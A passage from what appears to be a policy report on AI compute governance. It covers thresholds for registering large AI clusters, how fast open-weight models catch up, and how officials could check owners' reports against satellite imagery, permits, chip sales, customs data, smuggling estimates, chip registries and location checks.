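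Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the owners of the most compute to discover most new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They think monitoring the largest clusters would help a government find the training runs most likely to produce such capabilities, at least for a time.

The argument is weaker for some kinds of model. If performance has a ceiling, the leaders reach it and everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger cluster gives its owner almost no advantage at that task. Some specialized models also need little compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at about 10^20 FLOP, at most a thousandth of GPT-3's. A cluster register would do little to help predict who will build the next model of that kind, even though such a model might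 help someone design a biological weapon.

The basic model also assumes that everyone gets better algorithms at the same time and uses only models they have trained themselves. In practice, leading developers keep many of their methods secret, which slows the spread of capabilities. Developers who publish a model's parameters speed up that spread, because others can then use the model without training one themselves.

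### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough measure of how quickly a capability spreads. Epoch AI found that the best of them had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Closed models have also improved, and Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. This fits the prediction that access widens while the leaders move ahead.

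The real lag may be longer than four months. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An estimate of four to eight months seems reasonable for general capabilities.

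These figures don't measure how soon a small developer could train such a model, because companies with substantial budgets make many of the best open ones. Even those companies may not own or rent a cluster large enough to report. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models, spent $216 million on research compute in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 12,300 H100s for the whole year, far fewer than the 2023 order's threshold.

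Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. Epoch AI found that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. A reporting duty could not practically cover everyone who owns a gaming GPU. A register of large clusters can therefore give a government early notice of where new capabilities may appear, but very little information about who has them a year later.

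The lag also affects how often owners should report. Suppose a company completes a large cluster in January, trains a model for a month and releases it in March. An open model of similar ability might follow between July and November. Under S. 4727, which requires yearly reports, the government might first hear of the cluster after the capability had spread. The Bureau's 2024 draft called for quarterly notices covering the next six months, which would have arrived before training began. California's requirement to report when a data center receives power would also usually give notice in time.

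### Ways to set the threshold

Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's training threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, because leading runs have grown so much. Barnett would lower a training threshold as algorithms improve, to stop anyone from training a dangerous model below it.

A regulator faces the same choice with a cluster threshold. It would have to raise the threshold from 10^20 FLOP/s to 1.25 × 10^22 after three years to keep pace with leading runs that grow fivefold a year. To keep covering the capability in the example, it would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^18 over the same period, even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress. The first figure is about 3,400 times the second, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

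| Threshold | Who reports | Effect of time | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed FLOP/s | At first, only owners of leading clusters | The list grows, while old capabilities need ever smaller clusters | Easy once the rule names a number format |
| FLOP/s with regular revision | Depends on whether officials raise or lower it | Works only if officials act promptly | The same |
| Share of world capacity | Owners of the largest clusters | Rises automatically with the industry | Hard, because the world total is uncertain |
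| Largest N owners | A fixed number of owners | The list stays short, but owners just outside it keep growing | Hard, because owners don't know their rank |
| Electrical power | Operators of large sites, with or without AI chips | Each site can do more computing as chips improve | Easiest, because sites already meter their power |
| Memory | Owners of clusters that can hold large models | Misses more as small models improve | Easy from the number and type of chips |

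Defining the threshold as a share of world computing capacity would keep the list of reported clusters short. If the threshold were 0.5%, at most 200 clusters could meet it. But owners can't calculate their share without a trusted figure for the world total, and Epoch AI's database of data centers covers less than half of that total. A government would have to publish a new FLOP/s threshold each year, based on the best available estimate. In effect, a formula would revise the threshold regularly, which is an advantage over leaving the timing to officials. Ansari notes that the EU's power to amend its training threshold has no such formula.

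Requiring reports from the 20 largest owners would also keep the list short, and it would cover their chips at every site. But to identify those 20, the government would have to collect figures from a larger group, so it would need a second, lower threshold. Owners outside the 20 could still become important, since at fivefold growth a year, an owner with 1% of the leader's capacity would exceed the leader's present capacity in three years.

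A power threshold is the most practical kind for finding sites, but it becomes less effective as algorithms and chips improve. Suppose the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 a year and the work chips do per watt doubles every two years. The 158 MW run in the example would then need less than 50 MW within ten months, less than 10 MW after about two years and 2 MW after three. California's threshold would therefore still cover the run for more than a year after it fell below the 50 MW threshold in the two AI bills.

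Memory is more useful as an item in the report than as the test for who must file one. Fifteen H100s can hold the 1,200 GB needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model, so a memory threshold low enough to cover every cluster that can hold such a training run would require reports from anyone with two standard H100 servers.

The best arrangement probably has two thresholds. Energy agencies could keep a long list of sites above 1 or 10 MW, with the number and type of chips at each. Owners with computing capacity above a much higher FLOP/s threshold would answer detailed questions about their plans and tenants, and the government would update that threshold every year by a published formula. The long list would stay useful for longer, but no threshold would stop anyone from downloading a model.

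Once a capability has spread, a government needs measures that don't depend on finding the hardware. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that governments have time to prepare. If a model could help people design a pathogen, for example, a government could tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders before similar models became widely available.

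## How reports can be checked against outside evidence

A report contains only what the owner declares, and an owner might undercount its chips, leave out a site or file nothing. Officials can look for these gaps because a large cluster leaves evidence that other people can see or record. It needs heavy cooling equipment, permits and a grid connection, its cost appears in company accounts, and its chips appear in sales and customs records.

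### Estimating size from the air

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment is a rough guide to how much computing equipment it holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group uses this for its public database of AI data centers. Its analysts recognize a site from three features in satellite images: cooling units on or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. They then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products:

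power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the units also remove.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

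Epoch AI could compare its model with the true cooling capacity in only two cases. At other sites it used separate estimates, such as one based on the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates. Epoch AI concludes that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model to fit some of this reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts first mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

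An error of a factor of 1.4 matters most near a threshold. If the analysts estimate that a site has 140 MW of computing equipment, and all of it is H100 servers, the estimate works out to about 99,000 H100s, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 70,000 to 138,000. An official couldn't tell whether the cluster reached 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which takes about 101,000 H100s. The same estimate would be good enough to challenge an owner who reported 30,000 H100s.

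Not knowing which chips a data center uses can cause a larger error. By Epoch AI's estimates, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis provides the equivalent of about 1,180 H100s per megawatt, while a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia provides about 480. Two buildings with identical cooling could therefore differ in computing power by a factor of about 2.5. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a data center uses, it looks at which ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

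Repeated images also show when a site starts working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the Inner Mongolian site from bare land:

| Date | Evidence | Computing equipment | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | None | None |
| June 2025 | First building finished, cooling fans turning | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Fans turning at a second building, cars parked outside | 87 MW | 41,000 |
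| August 2026 | Fans turning at a third building | 170 MW | 81,000 |

The fans leave colored traces in the images when they turn. In August 2026 the site reached an estimated 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, almost three years after land clearing began.

### Permits, grid connections and company accounts

Permits can reveal a site before there is much to photograph. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest new sites increasingly have less backup than full load requires. Estimates based on generators alone can therefore be too low. Companies also change their plans after they file, and many local governments, especially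 outside the United States, don't put permits online.

Grid records also help check reports. The size of a connection or substation limits how much power a site can draw from the grid, though a site with its own gas turbines can use more. Some grid operators publish large requests. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported on new loads in 2024, many of them large data centers.

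Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including direct reports and results from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. This kind of agreement is more convincing than any single estimate, because a false report from the owner would contradict several records that different people made for different purposes.

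Company accounts give a less precise check. Epoch AI assumes that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, an owner that spent $10 billion on a site should have about 260 MW of equipment there. But the cost per watt varies with the chips, the price the owner negotiated and local wages, and many companies publish only one total for all their projects. So accounts are more useful for checking whether an owner's reports add up to a plausible total than for checking one cluster.

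### What public trackers find without legal powers

On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of computing equipment. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because nobody knows the world total exactly.

The analysts find most sites through news, company announcements and other databases, then locate them in images. They first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They then searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana.

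Outside estimates can change in jumps. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 MW of computing equipment in September, and its database still listed that figure on November 27 but listed 1,246 MW three days later. A site can't install a third more equipment in three days, so the jump probably reflects when Epoch AI recorded a new stage as operational. An official checking a quarterly report against the database would need the date of each estimate as well as its size.

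Trackers also disagree. SemiAnalysis sells its own estimates, which also rely on satellite images. According to datacenterrichness's *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Clusters are much harder to track without systematic use of images. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al.), which describes an older dataset built mostly from public reports, estimates that the roughly 500 clusters in it covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity as of March 2025. Companies owned 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. The United States had about 75% and China 15%. These shares could be skewed if some owners disclose more than others, which is why the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds. The shift to company ownership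 is also likely to make voluntary disclosure less complete, since companies have less reason than universities to publicize new machines.

#### What a mandatory report would add

A report that gave only the owner, location and size of the very largest American sites would add little to what a small research group already publishes. The same report on other American sites would add more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States. The database, which is the best public tracker, covers 46% of the worldwide total, so even if every site in it were American, it would cover only about 64% of American AI compute. On the central estimates, then, it misses more than a third. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

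A report could also give the number and type of chips, which would remove the largest source of error in the satellite estimates. And it could name the companies that rent space in each building, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, and the contracts for particular buildings are often secret.

### Counting chips from sales and customs records

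Officials can also compare owners' reports with chip sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes a January 2026 estimate of the world total. Epoch AI based it on financial reports and analysts' figures because manufacturers seldom publish exact sales. If the chips reported in a country added up to far less than the number sold there, officials would know that some were missing from the reports, but not who owned them.

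The evidence from chip sales and the evidence from satellite images are not fully independent. Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and installs them in its own data centers, so there are few sales to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* therefore starts with two large sites that hold an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and assumes that these are perhaps half of the total, which implies about 2.6 million. If the estimate for the two sites is 20% too high, the total will be too, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. A manufacturer's production figures would be a better check.

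Importing and exporting countries are both supposed to record the trade between them, so a large mismatch in their customs records can point to hidden shipments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, because the trade category covers servers of all kinds and ordinary errors can also cause mismatches.

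#### How many chips smugglers take out of the records

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world total but roughly a third of China's.

The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI discounts the weaker allegations, then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks comes to light, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. This share affects the result more than any other assumption. Before the discounts, dividing 300,000 by 80% gives 375,000, while dividing by 10% gives 3 million. With the discounts, the median estimate is about 530,000.

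The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The median for both years combined was about 700,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published similar estimates:

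| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its second calculation. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range is almost three times the cluster threshold in the 2023 order.

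Smuggling is a minor problem for a register of American clusters, but it matters more for a count of the world's chips. A loss of 3% is then more serious than its size suggests, because the missing chips are concentrated in a country where the United States can't require reports. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may also lack the financial and supply-chain records that would help investigators trace them later.

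### Chip registries

A registry is meant to prevent such losses by tracking each chip from production to disposal. The factory records the chip's serial number. Every later owner reports buying, moving or selling the chip, and the last owner reports scrapping it, ideally with proof. At any time, the number of chips produced should equal the number registered to current owners plus the number scrapped. Any chip in neither group is missing.

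Inspectors can check a registry's entries by sampling instead of counting every chip. Suppose a registry lists 50,000 chips at a site and 5% of them are missing. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The sample has to come from the registry, because a sample of the chips present at the site would never include a missing one.

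According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to only about 86,000. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on November 23, 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 GPUs went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. But with 37% of the chips unaccounted for, a random check of ten serial numbers would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

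A full registry would be a very valuable commercial secret, and officials would have to protect it at least as carefully as a list of clusters.

### Location checks by signal delay

An inspector can't visit every site often, so several proposals would have the chips help to confirm where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in fiber, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 100 kilometers. (Radio links are faster, and a strict limit would be 150.)

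If a server in Singapore messages a chip and receives an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers by fiber. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, and an answer from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A quick answer is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. Busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays, so a slow answer is only weak evidence that it is far away. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around the server, and measurements from several servers narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

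Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. The tool judges location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA will use the tool to verify chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security inspects a site, and will also make its own visits after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

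Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date and that, according to CSET, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a data center in Johor Bahru from one across the strait in Singapore. The software also covers few GPUs so far. Even if all of the more than 100,000 GPUs that have it were the latest types, they would make up only about 2% of the 15 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's January estimate.

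A location check could confirm that the chips an owner lists in a cluster report are roughly where the owner says they are. It wouldn't reveal chips the owner left out, unless a registry already linked their serial numbers to that owner.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final version of the yearly defense bill. Congress had not yet released that version's text or voted on it. The defense bill has passed every year for half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

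The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose the mechanism, such as location signals or regular audits at the customer's site. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists legal attestations as another possibility. If the department chose those, it would again be relying on what owners declare.

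Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The criticism is sensible, and the department could address it in its own rules. She also notes that the act would allow, but not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported chip. Such a record would be a partial chip registry, since it would leave out the chips that stay in the United States, which are most of the world's chips.

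Industry has disputed whether location signals are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing, but its announcement two weeks later supports Foster's account.

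The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could write the rules and follow up on alerts, but they couldn't regularly inspect data centers around the world, so much of the checking would fall to exporters and their customers.

#### The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule

An earlier American rule would have applied more widely abroad. In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners were exempt, China and other countries under US arms embargoes were effectively barred, and the rest faced limits.

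A data-center company could have avoided most of those limits by obtaining approved status, which would have required it to meet American security standards, report regularly to the Bureau and accept visits from US officials. Companies with the broadest approval would have had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 partner countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. To show that they met these percentages, they would have had to account for their chips country by country, which no American rule now requires.

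The rule was due to take effect on May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration promised new restrictions, which had not appeared when Mondaq published a legal briefing on the subject in 2026. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers some of the same data centers, but only if they serve Chinese customers.

### How long a large site could stay unknown

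Defenders of hardware monitoring argue that an undeclared site of 100 MW or more would soon be detected. Construction takes one to two years, free satellite images can show cleared land and new buildings, and the site needs power, suppliers and hundreds of workers. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat.

Skeptics reply that seeing a building doesn't reveal what it holds. Epoch AI concedes that some sites are too obscure to appear in any source it searches, and that Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Barnett worries about military sites, which governments may refuse to open to foreign inspectors even if they contain no AI chips. A rival could see such a site from above and still be unable to rule out a cluster.

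Satellite images show every stage of the Huawei site's construction, but the project began with a public ceremony, so analysts knew where to look. Epoch AI published its detailed report on the site in November 2026, about 17 months after the first building began operating. A government with its own satellites and more analysts could presumably have been faster.

On this evidence, an ordinary American company probably couldn't keep a site of 100 MW or more secret until it opened, though it might conceal the site's purpose. A government that controlled its own permits, power companies and press might keep the purpose of a similar site uncertain for a year or more after it began operating. These are rough judgments because no one can count undiscovered sites.

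The largest sites are also becoming harder to hide because they keep growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A hidden site with 150 MW of computing equipment would be about an eighth of the size of Colossus 2 today. If the trend continues, it would be about 3% of the size of the largest site in 20 months. It could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.
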